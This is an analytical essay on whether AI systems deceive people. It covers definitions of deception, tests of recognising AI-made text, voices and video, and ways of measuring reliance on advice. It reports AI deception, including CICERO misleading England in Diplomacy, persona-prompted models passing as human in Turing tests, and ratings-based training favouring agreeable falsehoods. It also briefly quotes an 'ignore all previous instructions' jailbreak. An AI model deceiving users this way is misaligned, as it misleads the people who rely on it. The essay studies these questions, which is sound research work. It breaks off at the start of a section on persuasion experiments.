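# Whether AI systems can systematically deceive people across many domains

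## What it means to be deceived by an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write text, hold conversations, imitate voices and advise people on matters from tax to medicine. Many of them are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word and then trained further to work as chatbots such as ChatGPT. People form false beliefs from using these systems when they mistake AI-made material for human work, accept a false claim that a chatbot argues for, or follow wrong advice. Whether such cases amount to systematic deception across many fields depends partly on the evidence and partly on how deception is defined, since the same experiment can show deception under one definition and only mistakes under another.

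Ordinary talk about deceptive AI conflates a false output from the system, a false belief in the user, and a system that produces the false belief because the belief serves some goal. A false output creates no false belief if the user spots the mistake, and a true statement can create one. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but it implies that she has not seen him, when in fact she went on a date with him the night before.

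An AI system can mislead a person about something without saying anything about it. In May 2018 Google played a recording of Duplex, a program that telephones businesses, booking an appointment at a hair salon in a synthetic voice with pauses and hesitations. The salon's employee believed she was talking to a person, as the media scholar Natale recounts in *Deceitful Media* (2021), though some commentators doubted that the recording was genuine. Duplex could give her that belief even if everything it said about the appointment was true.

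A false output can also mislead someone without serving any goal. For example, a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty and the reader believes it, but the reader's mistake serves no objective in the system's training or instructions. Most of the argument about the word "deception" is about what else must be true of a case like this for it to count as deception.

### Whether deception needs intent

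Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. The person must actually come to hold the false belief, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but has not deceived anyone. The definition also excludes accidents. If Steffi announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis, she has misled him without deceiving him. Some philosophers, including Chisholm and Feehan, do allow unintentional deception, so the requirement of intent is the majority position but is not settled.

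The requirement that the deceiver believe the claim to be false is even harder to defend. Suppose Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he seems to have deceived her. The philosopher Thomas Carson amended the definition to cover such cases by requiring only that the deceiver lack the belief that the claim is true. For AI systems, the serious objection is that philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether these systems have beliefs or intentions at all, and no experiment on users can settle that. Under the traditional definition, nobody could say whether a chatbot had deceived a thousand people until that dispute was resolved, even though their false beliefs could be counted.

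*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by defining deception through behaviour. A system deceives when it regularly causes false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. The paper's fullest case is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals, against people. Meta had tried to train CICERO to be largely honest. Playing France, CICERO arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that the attack could begin. The messages show that the plan depended on England's mistaken trust, and seeing this doesn't require a theory of CICERO's mind.

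Some critics reply that a language model only plays roles, and others that it strings words together without understanding them. Park and colleagues answer that the same behaviour can be measured in either case, because a model can play a deceptive role and a program that predicts words can produce text that leaves people with true or false beliefs. They also argue that AI systems may well have beliefs and goals, based on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain part in producing behaviour. Their definition is stronger because it does not depend on this argument.

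The definition is also too broad. Park and colleagues count imitation as a kind of deception, and give the example of a language model repeating the common misconception that cracking one's knuckles may cause arthritis. Here the "outcome other than the truth" is matching the text people write. But nearly every false sentence from a language model results partly from training on human text, so if this is deception, few false sentences would count as errors instead. Park and colleagues say that chatbots' confabulations are not in themselves the learned deception they have in mind, yet the knuckle example seems to differ from a confabulation only in that the mistake is a common one.

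The reader's false belief in this example is of no use to the system. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), partly addresses this with a scheme from signalling theory, in which a sender emits a signal, a receiver forms a false belief and acts on it, and the action benefits the sender. The scheme sets intentions aside and defines "benefit" as an outcome in line with the system's objectives. It therefore excludes the knuckle-cracking example, since making readers worry about arthritis serves no objective of the system. But it also excludes any false belief on which nobody acts, even if the action would have benefited the system.

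Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023 to keep intent in the definition of deception but define it by behaviour. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises the proposal, an agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) over some alternative. The test is to suppose that the outcome were guaranteed whatever the agent did. If the alternative policy would then be just as good for the agent, it was causing the outcome intentionally. It follows that an agent cannot intend what it cannot influence, and that misleading someone by accident is not deception.

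A small game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) makes the steps concrete:

- Player S is usually strong and occasionally weak. S can defend or retreat, and player T then decides whether to attack.
- Because S is rarely weak, S does best by always defending, which signals strength. T does best by attacking only when S retreats.
- Now fix T's policy, so that T never attacks. S would switch to the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak.
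- S's bluff therefore existed to stop the attack, and S intended that outcome.

The test gives sensible results in the earlier cases. If England were guaranteed to leave the North Sea to France, CICERO's promise would serve no purpose. The model would still write the same claim about knuckles if readers were guaranteed to believe it, because their belief did not shape the sentence.

The best objection is that the test is easy to run in a game with two moves but very hard to run on a chatbot. The result can depend on which alternative policy is chosen for comparison, and nobody can guarantee that a user will hold a given belief and then retrain the model to see what it would have written. It is also unclear what counts as the agent. The 2023 experiments use a definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A finished chatbot with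 fixed parameters may not adapt in that way, although the process that trained it did. One response is to say that the trained system inherits the goal. Another is to look at the designers' intent instead, as *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* does. The evidence will usually be indirect in both cases.

Natale, by contrast, widens the concept. His term "banal deception" covers everyday features of a technology that draw on its users' habits of perception, such as a name, a humanlike voice, or a turn of phrase that invites people to attribute a personality to a program. This kind of deception is ordinary and useful to users, who take it for granted. For example, people say goodnight to a voice assistant even though they know it does not sleep. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same label to false or inaccurate answers from ChatGPT.

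Natale anticipates the objection that this makes deception no different from normal perception. He replies that deception is a spectrum, ranging from fraud and lies to devices that nobody recognises as deceptive, and that studying those devices helps us understand fraud and lies. That is a fair reason to study both, but it does not help anyone count how many people hold false beliefs, because the person saying goodnight to the assistant may hold none. The same voice is deceptive in a stricter sense when the listener believes a person is speaking, as at the hair salon.

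Some people argue that language models do not deceive because truth plays no part in what they do. They start from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is speech without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead others away from it, whereas a language model, on this view, produces true and false sentences by the same process of estimating which words are likely to come next. They therefore reject the word "lie" for the false sentences. They also reject "hallucination", the usual word for a confident false output, because it suggests a failed attempt to perceive the world. Some add that if a chatbot's design gives the impression of concern for truth, the design may mislead users about what kind of activity they are taking part in.

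This is a useful corrective as a description of how text generation works, but someone can deceive while being indifferent to the truth, as Michael was to the state of the bridge. A process with no regard for truth can also favour falsehoods when they are rewarded. Developers commonly train chatbots further on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training makes falsehoods they agree with more frequent than falsehoods they disagree with, and those answers are rewarded partly because raters believe they are correct. The resulting errors are slanted towards what raters already think, which the word "indifferent" does not capture.

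Experiments can proceed without settling this dispute if they define deception functionally and include the narrower condition. A system *deceives* a person when it produces a false belief in that person and does so because the belief serves a goal that someone gave the system or trained it towards. An *error* is a false output that serves no such goal. Neither term implies anything about conscious intent. When a user or researcher instructs the model to argue for a falsehood, the goal comes from that person, who also has the intent in the traditional sense, though the system does the deceiving.

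Deception is a form of manipulation that works through false beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation, which bypasses a person's capacity to reason, from rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons the person can examine. The study also separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour, and it found that the frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict success. Deceiving someone requires that they hold a false belief as a result, so a test that scores only what a model writes measures only attempts at deception.

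### Error, steering and what the user knows

A person can hold false beliefs after using an AI system simply because they don't know how often it is wrong. Philosophers make a related distinction between keeping someone ignorant and deceiving them. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from believing that it is Riga. Likewise, a user who has no idea how often a chatbot errs is ignorant, while one who thinks it never errs is mistaken. The chatbot has deceived the mistaken user only if it produced that belief in pursuit of a goal, for instance because training rewarded a confident tone that people rated highly.

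Two questions need separate answers: whether the system is erring or *steering*, and what the user knows. A system steers when its false outputs occur where they serve a goal, or lean in a direction that serves one.

| | The user knows the error rate | The user does not know the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| **The system errs** | The user can match trust and checking to the risk. Some wrong answers still get through. | The user trusts too much or too little. Information about accuracy would help. |
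| **The system steers** | The user expects the right number of wrong answers and may look for them in the wrong places. | The user lacks the rate and has no reason to suspect a slant. Information about accuracy mends only part of the problem. |

The lower left cell is surprising because knowing a system's accuracy can fail to protect the user. In a constructed example, a system gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. The user knows the error rate but has time to check only 20 answers, so she checks the 20 that are easiest to check. If the wrong answers are scattered at random, she can expect to catch 20 × 10/100 = 2 of them. If all 10 are among the answers she cannot check, she catches none, however many times she repeats the process. Her belief that the error rate is 10 percent is correct in both cases.

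She goes on to accept about 8 wrong answers in the random case and 10 in the steered one, a modest difference. The larger loss is that she can no longer learn anything from her checks. All 20 answers she checks are right, so she could naturally but wrongly conclude that the system has improved. She also knew less about its limits than it seemed, because knowing them includes knowing where the system is wrong as well as how often.

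A user who trusted the published rate could treat the same fact as a warning. If wrong answers were placed at random, the chance of catching none in one batch of 100 would be about 9.5 percent, so one clean batch means little. The chance of three clean batches in a row would be less than one in a thousand. Even then, she could not conclude that the system was steering, because questions whose answers are hard to check are often hard to answer, and ordinary errors may be more common there. She would have to look at the direction of the mistakes, for example whether the wrong product recommendations all favour one seller. If she can get any answer checked at some expense, it is better to choose the 20 at random, since that catches about two wrong answers on average, wherever they are.

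Researchers can detect deception more easily than a user can, because they can ask a model the same question under different conditions. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by asking which company developed the first commercial microprocessor, which was Intel. A model that replies "AMD" every time is hallucinating, and one that names a new company on each attempt is guessing. A model gives reason to suspect deception if it replies "Intel" to the plain question but "AMD" to a user who mentions being a loyal AMD customer.

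Their main test avoids such cues and uses logic puzzles about invented people. The model reads who can contact whom, together with rules for passing contact along a chain, and has to say whether one person can reach another. Wu and colleagues compute two scores:

- The *intention score* compares success on puzzles whose right answer is yes with success on equally hard puzzles whose right answer is no. In its simplest form it is log[P(correct | answer is yes) / P(correct | answer is no)]. A value near zero means no lean towards either kind of answer.
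- The *behaviour score* is the probability that the model gets a hard question wrong while getting right a simpler question contained in it. The simple answer stands in for what the model "believes".

The study also asked each question in a logically reversed form, to cancel out any bias toward answering "yes" or "no". Across 16 leading models of the time, the two scores tended to rise together and to be higher on harder puzzles. Larger models did not always score lower.

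Wu and colleagues concede that neither score is enough on its own. A high intention score could come from a systematic mistake, and a high behaviour score could come from a model that handles short chains but loses track in long ones. They regard high values on both as strong evidence of deception. That seems too strong, because a model that loses track in a long chain and then falls back on a habitual answer could score high on both. The scores also don't establish deception in the functional sense, since giving a reader a false belief serves no purpose in these puzzles. The method is good at showing that wrong answers have a pattern, but a finding of deception would also need evidence of what purpose the pattern serves. Users cannot tell error from intent because they see only the answers addressed to them.

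### "Systematically" and "across many domains"

In Park and colleagues' definition, "systematic" means that the AI system's false outputs form a regular pattern rather than a coincidence. A claim that AI systems systematically deceive *people* also requires a pattern among the people, which has three parts.

The false belief has to arise more often than it would from guessing or in a comparable group without the system. Suppose people judge whether their conversation partners are human. If they call the AI partner human half of the time, they cannot tell, but they do not lean towards the false belief. They would lean towards it if they called the AI partner human 70 percent of the time.

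The mistakes also have to lean in a direction that someone who knew the system's goal could have predicted. For example, a chatbot might leave most investors too optimistic about a share, rather than spreading confusion that leaves as many too pessimistic as too optimistic.

Finally, the effect has to persist with repeated exposure, since many tricks work only once. If people stop falling for synthetic voices after hearing them for a week, the first week's result was due to their unfamiliarity with the technology. A study that tests each participant in a single session cannot show persistence, however large its sample.

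"Across many domains" is ambiguous in a way that matters more than it first appears. It can mean that studies find an average effect in each of many fields. It can also mean that the same individuals fall for false claims in one field after another. Suppose that an AI system misleads 30 percent of people in medicine, 30 percent in finance and 30 percent in politics. At least three populations fit those figures:

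| Who forms the false beliefs | Misled in at least one field | Misled in all three |
|---|---|---|
| The same people each time | 30% | 30% |
| People at random, independently in each field | 65.7% | 2.7% |
| Different people each time, with no overlap | 90% | 0% |

In the top row, a minority is gullible and most people are safe in every field. In the bottom row, almost everyone is vulnerable in one field, and no one in more than one. This is roughly what one would expect if knowledge of a field protected people and most people knew two of the three fields. Researchers cannot distinguish these populations using separate averages for each field. They have to test the same people in several fields and record what each person knows about each field.

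Evidence of average effects is easier to collect. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Manipulation differed between the fields, and results also differed significantly between the countries. An effect that appears in several fields may therefore be larger in some than in others, and an average across all of them can hide a field with little effect.

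### Measuring reliance on advice

When an AI system gives advice, researchers can observe what people do with it more easily than what they believe. Two conditional probabilities describe the ways of going wrong:

- *Overreliance* is P(follow | advice wrong), the share of wrong advice that a person follows.
- *Underreliance* is P(reject | advice right), the share of right advice that a person turns down.

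A person who follows every recommendation the system makes has an overreliance of 1 and an underreliance of 0, and a person who ignores the system has the reverse. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's recommendation replace one's own checking. Others include a lack of time and of the knowledge needed to spot the mistake.

Both figures are necessary because a person's overall trust can match a system's accuracy even when the person chooses poorly which advice to follow. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a person follows 80 of them. The person's rate of reliance equals the system's accuracy, which is what good calibration usually means. But if those 80 consist of 68 right pieces and 12 wrong ones, the person has rejected 12 of the 80 right pieces, an underreliance of 0.15, and accepted 12 of the 20 wrong ones, an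 overreliance of 0.6.

Overreliance, P(follow | advice wrong), does not measure deception. It can include people who would have made the same mistake unaided, and only a comparison group that decides without the advice, or with correct advice, can show how many. It can also include people who follow a recommendation they do not believe because workplace rules or a long queue leave them little choice. Nor does it distinguish a slip from wrong advice that served somebody's purpose, so the study must be designed to tell them apart.

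## Tests of whether people can recognise AI-made material

Many experiments use recognition tests, in which researchers collect items whose origin they know, show them to people, and ask whether a person or an AI system made each one. They then compare the answers with what guessing would produce.

Outside the laboratory, it is often unknown whether material was made by AI. Digital Trends reports that in 2026 online readers alleged that three of the five winning entries in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize were AI-generated. An AI-detection program also flagged them, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. The readers may well have been right, but nobody can calculate how accurate they were without knowing how the stories were written.

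### Scoring a recognition test

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items that people label correctly. It mixes up how well people can tell AI items from human ones with how ready they are to say "AI" in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made under uncertainty, separates the two. It starts from two rates:

- The *hit rate* is the share of AI items that people call AI.
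- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of human items that people call AI.

A function called z turns each rate into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50 percent has a z of 0, and a rate of 84 percent has a z of about 1. Two scores follow:

- Sensitivity is d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms). It is zero when people say "AI" equally often to AI items and human items, and it grows as the two rates move apart.
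- Bias is c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]. A negative value means that people lean towards saying "AI", and a positive value means that they lean towards "human".

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of AI and human items, and people call 70 percent of the AI items and 50 percent of the human items "AI". They are right about 70 percent of the AI items and 50 percent of the human ones, so their accuracy is 60 percent. Since z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.50) is 0, d′ is about 0.52 and c is about −0.26. These people have a slight ability to tell the items apart, and they are suspicious. Other groups can reach the same accuracy while behaving very differently:

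| Group | AI items called AI | Human items called AI | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Trusting | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The trusting group lets 70 percent of the AI items through, while the suspicious group wrongly accuses half of the human authors.

The false-alarm rate also matters when a study reports only how many AI items people caught. Fifty percent is the right baseline for that figure only if people also call half of the human items AI. If they call 24 percent of human items AI, someone guessing at that rate would catch 24 percent of the AI items, so a hit rate of 50 percent would be evidence of real ability.

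### Conversation

In a two-party Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with one hidden partner at a time and tries to work out whether the partner is a person. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports that after five minutes judges called GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, human 54 percent of the time and called real people human 67 percent of the time. Judges therefore correctly identified GPT-4 as a machine 46 percent of the time (the hit rate) and mistook people for machines 33 percent of the time (the false-alarm rate). These rates give a d′ of about 0.34, where zero would mean that judges could not tell the two apart. The judges had a slight ability to do so, but their general tendency to answer "human" obscured it in the 54 percent figure.

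In the three-party Turing test, the judge talks to a person and a program at the same time and has to pick the person. Because exactly one of them is human, a judge's general trust gives the program no advantage, and 50 percent is the correct chance level. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. They analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. They then ran 396 games of 15 minutes with 205 other Prolific participants, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

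Some of the models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona, which told them to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The 1960s program ELIZA, which follows simple rules, served as a check that judges were paying attention. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the program as the human:

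| System | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

These are cases of functional deception, since the researchers gave each model the goal of convincing the judge. When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, judges also leaned towards the false belief. They picked the model as the human nearly three times as often as they picked the actual person, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-5's result is weaker evidence of such a lean, since it was only marginally above chance after correction for multiple tests.

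Jones and Bergen explain judges' tendency to pick the model as the human by saying that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave. A model can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. Similarly, some judges picked ELIZA because they thought an AI system would not be so rude. The comparison was also a little unfair to the human participants, because the model was told to play an introverted 19-year-old and they were not. Jones and Bergen suggest that people given the same role might have done as well as the model.

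The result applies less to everyday chatbots because it depended heavily on the persona. Without an instruction to adopt one, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, and neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa passed with the undergraduates. But anyone who wants a chatbot to pose as a person can write such an instruction, so this limit does little to protect someone dealing with a stranger online.

Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. These tactics were rare, and Jones and Bergen point out that better judges may have been more likely to think of them. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy.

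In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested whether a smaller language would expose a model trained mainly on English. They ran the test in Finland in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2 and predicted that Finnish judges would do better than chance. They asked the model to write its own role instructions so that its performance would not depend on their skill. In 36 completed games, 17 judges ended with the right answer, 16 ended with the wrong one, and 3 were too unsure to count either way.

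Segersven and Henttonen tested 36 judges, a small sample for a claim that people cannot tell a model's answers from a human's. They scored each judge from −1 for a wrong answer to 1 for a right one, and the average was 0.03. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, about 68 percent of answers would be right, which is a useful degree of skill. The program told the model how long the human's answer was, which removed one possible clue.

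Sixteen judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, in a total of 23 judgements. Of these, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong, and 6 were undecided. The model had written most of the colloquial answers. In earlier games, where people tried to pass as members of a social group, local language had been the most reliable way to expose an outsider. The judges knew their own language well, but an outdated belief about what a chatbot could write misled them.

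### Stories, news and other prose

Readers of a finished text cannot ask questions, so they have less evidence to judge by. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 people rate short fiction, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026). People wrote three of the six stories and ChatGPT wrote the other three, though Digital Trends does not specify the version. Sears and Weisberg told readers who had written each story, sometimes falsely.

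Readers found the AI stories more absorbing and better written than the human ones. They also gave higher marks to stories labelled as human work, whoever had written them. AI stories falsely labelled as human therefore did best, as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) also reports. These results show that quality is a poor clue to origin, because a reader who expects AI fiction to be dull will assume the better story is the human one. However, this part of the study does not measure recognition, since the researchers' label created the false belief about the author.

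In a follow-up that measured recognition directly, participants read one human story and one AI story on the same theme and said which was which. They were right about as often as chance. People who described themselves as more familiar with AI systems did noticeably better, whereas familiarity made no difference among the Turing-test judges. Familiarity may help more with a text that people can reread than with a live conversation, but both studies relied on self-reports, which are a rough measure of what people know.

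A study of news articles found a similar result. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on articles written by people or by six language models. Participants' ratings of whether a person or a machine wrote each article showed no statistically significant difference between the human articles and those from any of the models. Each person made only about two judgements, so the study provides little evidence on whether some readers are much better than others at telling them apart.

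People can still recognise some kinds of AI-written prose to a degree. In Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and judged whether a person or a language model had written each one. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75 percent. Justifications may be easier to identify than news reports because they show how the writer reasons, though the experiments do not isolate that cause.

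### Faces, voices and video

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed 315 people photographs of real faces mixed with faces from StyleGAN2, an image generator of the time. Accuracy was 48 percent, so most people already could not reliably tell synthetic faces from real ones before the current generation of tools. In a separate experiment, people rated the synthetic faces as slightly more trustworthy than the real ones. Image generators have since improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares pictures made from one prompt between March 2022 and November 2025, and the later ones are far more realistic.

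In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged whether speech was real or synthetic in an online game. The synthetic speech came from 138 systems or settings, and median accuracy was about 67 percent. People who rated their own computer skills at the top of a five-point scale reached 72 percent, a small but statistically significant advantage. Speech from commercial services and from systems built like language models was the hardest to detect.

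These listeners were also unusually suspicious. They were less accurate on real speech than on most categories of fake speech, so they often mistook real speech for fake. People could therefore get better at catching fake voices partly because they trust all recordings less, and that distrust harms anyone whose recording is real.

Telling whether a voice belongs to a particular person is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80 percent of cases. A listener can notice that a recording sounds slightly artificial and still believe it is her brother on a bad line. The game tests whether people notice that a recording sounds artificial, but an impersonator's success depends on whether they believe the claimed identity.

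The research on video is the most contradictory. Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers in a 2024 meta-analysis, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (a deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that passes for real). Average accuracy was 55.5 percent across all media and 57 percent for video, and neither figure was reliably above 50 percent. People did considerably better in several newer tests. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged 20 clips each and were right 75 percent of the time. They easily spotted clips with an altered visual style but had more trouble with small edits to real footage and with clips from Google's Veo 2, which had smoother motion. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), accuracy was 76 percent, and participants were less accurate on fakes than on real clips but equally confident about both.

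In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested people on clips from some of the newest generators, including Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Grok Imagine 1.0. About 118 students, mostly from technical universities, watched silent five-second clips of one person speaking. They correctly identified 76.0 percent of the real clips and 52.6 percent of the AI-generated ones, which the researchers describe as barely above chance.

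That reading understates how well the students did on average. They called 24 percent of real clips fake, so people with no ability to tell the difference would be expected to call about 24 percent of AI-made clips fake too. The students caught 52.6 percent. Their d′ was about 0.77, higher than for the judges who talked to GPT-4. Shykula and colleagues make the same comparison in their supplement for one generator, LTX 2.3. When that model started from the first frame of a real video, students caught 25.2 percent of its clips, so for practical purposes they could not tell them from real footage. They caught about 76 percent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0. The average hides these differences between generators, which matter because someone who wants to deceive would choose the most convincing one.

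It is also unclear whether AI-made video is harder to recognise when it is generated from a still image or from a written description alone. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) tested 87 people on clips from Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE. Participants recognised 79 percent of the clips made from an image but only 43 percent of those made from text alone. In Shykula and colleagues' test, clips from two of the three generators were harder to detect when they were made from an image. The two studies used different subject matter and generators, and neither supports a general rule about which method is more deceptive.

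The rates can be put on one scale. The d′ and c values below come from group averages and are therefore approximate:

| Test | AI items called AI | Human or real items called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in conversation (*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*) | 46% | 33% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Video from a written description (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 43% | 36% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
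| Video from a still image (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 79% | 36% | 1.16 | −0.22 |
| Speaking people, seven generators (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6% | 24% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Deepfake video (*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*) | 72% | 21% | 1.40 | 0.11 |

Sensitivity is above zero in every row, so people did better than guessing on average, though often not by enough to make their judgement of a single clip reliable.

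### Whether people suspect AI at all

Recognition tests tell people to look for AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) describes an experiment on what happens when nobody tells them to. Around November 2024, 647 Americans imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter or feedback on a project. GPT-4o wrote all the emails, and the researchers edited them lightly. The participants then rated Alex on traits such as sincerity and intelligence.

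The participants differed in what the researchers told them about the email. The scores below combine the ratings on a standardised scale on which zero is roughly the average:

| What participants heard about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it word by word | 0.39 |
| It might be Alex's work or a chatbot's | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who were told nothing about who wrote the email judged Alex about as favourably as people who were told that Alex had written all of it. The difference was 0.07 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Zhu and Molnar treat an uncertain reader's impression as a weighted average of the impressions of readers who are sure that Alex wrote the email and readers who are sure that a chatbot did. By that method, participants who were told that either could have written it behaved as if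 there were a 19 percent chance that it was the chatbot. For participants who were told nothing, the method gives at most about 6 percent, even at the edge of the confidence interval.

The participants had reason to be more suspicious than they were, since 46 percent said they had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Molnar's Samoa News article, *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was*, covers this experiment and a second one, which together had over 1,300 American participants. Even people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious by default. The University of Michigan's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use* reports that the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* has published the research.

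The communication researcher Timothy Levine offers a possible explanation in truth-default theory, which he set out in 2014. He argues that people normally accept what others tell them and consider whether it is honest only when something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, an inconsistent story or a warning. The habit is usually sensible because most messages are honest, but it leaves people open to the occasional lie. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, the remark that a chatbot might have written the email would be such a trigger, and it lowered the impression of Alex from 0.43 to 0.13.

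However, the theory concerns honesty, and an AI-written thank-you note need not contain a lie. Zhu and Molnar's broader explanation is that people attend to the facts in front of them when making a judgment and overlook possibilities that nothing brings to mind. Both explanations predict the pattern the researchers found. Under either one, many readers may have had no belief about who wrote the email when they gave Alex credit for effort. That would be closer to ignorance than to a false belief. The participants also only imagined the situation, and someone who knows a friend's writing style well might notice a change.

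### What short training achieves

Brief training moderately improves recognition. In another face experiment, Nightingale and Farid taught 219 new participants to look for common flaws in synthetic faces and told them after each answer whether they were right. Their accuracy reached 59 percent, compared with 48 percent in the untrained group. Across the studies that Diel and colleagues combined, people who had some form of help averaged about 65 percent. This help included training, AI detectors, and versions of the fakes with exaggerated flaws.

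Trainees can catch more fakes just by becoming more suspicious. Suppose that training raises the hit rate from 50 to 65 percent but also raises the false-alarm rate from 30 to 45 percent. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.52 before training and is 0.51 afterwards, so the trainees say "fake" more often but are no better at telling fakes from real items. If only the hit rate were reported, the training could look like a success.

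Lessons about particular flaws may also stop working when the generator changes. Shykula and colleagues saw this with detection software. Training one program only on HunyuanVideo clips raised its average performance across ten combinations of generator and method, but training it only on LTX clips lowered that average. People learn differently from software, but the Finnish judges had a similar problem when they relied on a sign of humanity that the model could already produce. Warning people how good fakes have become may stay useful longer than teaching them a list of flaws, but the studies above did not test this.

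### Origin, truth and base rates

People can be wrong about who made something without believing anything false about its subject, as when a salon employee took Duplex for a person. A reader can also correctly identify a news article as AI-written and still believe a false claim in it. Loth and colleagues distinguish these errors by asking participants to rate separately whether an article came from a machine and whether it was legitimate or fake. Most recognition tests measure only whether people can identify the origin, so a poor score cannot show how many people the content misled.

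A false belief about whether AI made something matters most when it helps achieve a goal. In a Turing test, producing that belief is the whole aim, and in a voice-cloning fraud, the victim sends money because she thinks she knows the caller. A reader who enjoys a short story and wrongly assumes a person wrote it also has a false belief, but it serves no goal of the system's unless someone instructed the system to pass as a person.

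Participants in recognition tests are also told that fakes are present, usually in large numbers. Half of the clips in Shykula and colleagues' study were fake. If only 1 in 100 clips in someone's news feed were fake, and she performed exactly as the students did, then out of 10,000 clips she would correctly flag about 53 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 2,376 of the 9,900 real ones. Only about 2 percent of the clips she flagged would be fake. She would soon learn to stop flagging clips, and would then miss nearly every fake.

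Everyday viewers can also use clues that the students lacked, such as who posted a clip, how it sounds and whether other outlets carry the story. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone. A test with silent five-second clips removes these clues, which lowers performance, but also gives a warning that few people get in daily life, which raises it. The score could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often people are fooled outside the test.

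## Experiments in which an AI system argues for a falsehood

Some experiments test whether an AI system can give people false beliefs about the world, not only about who wrote a text. Researchers ask participants how strongly they believe a claim, have a language model argue for a falsehood, and then ask again. Causing a false belief this way is functional deception, because the researchers set the goal.

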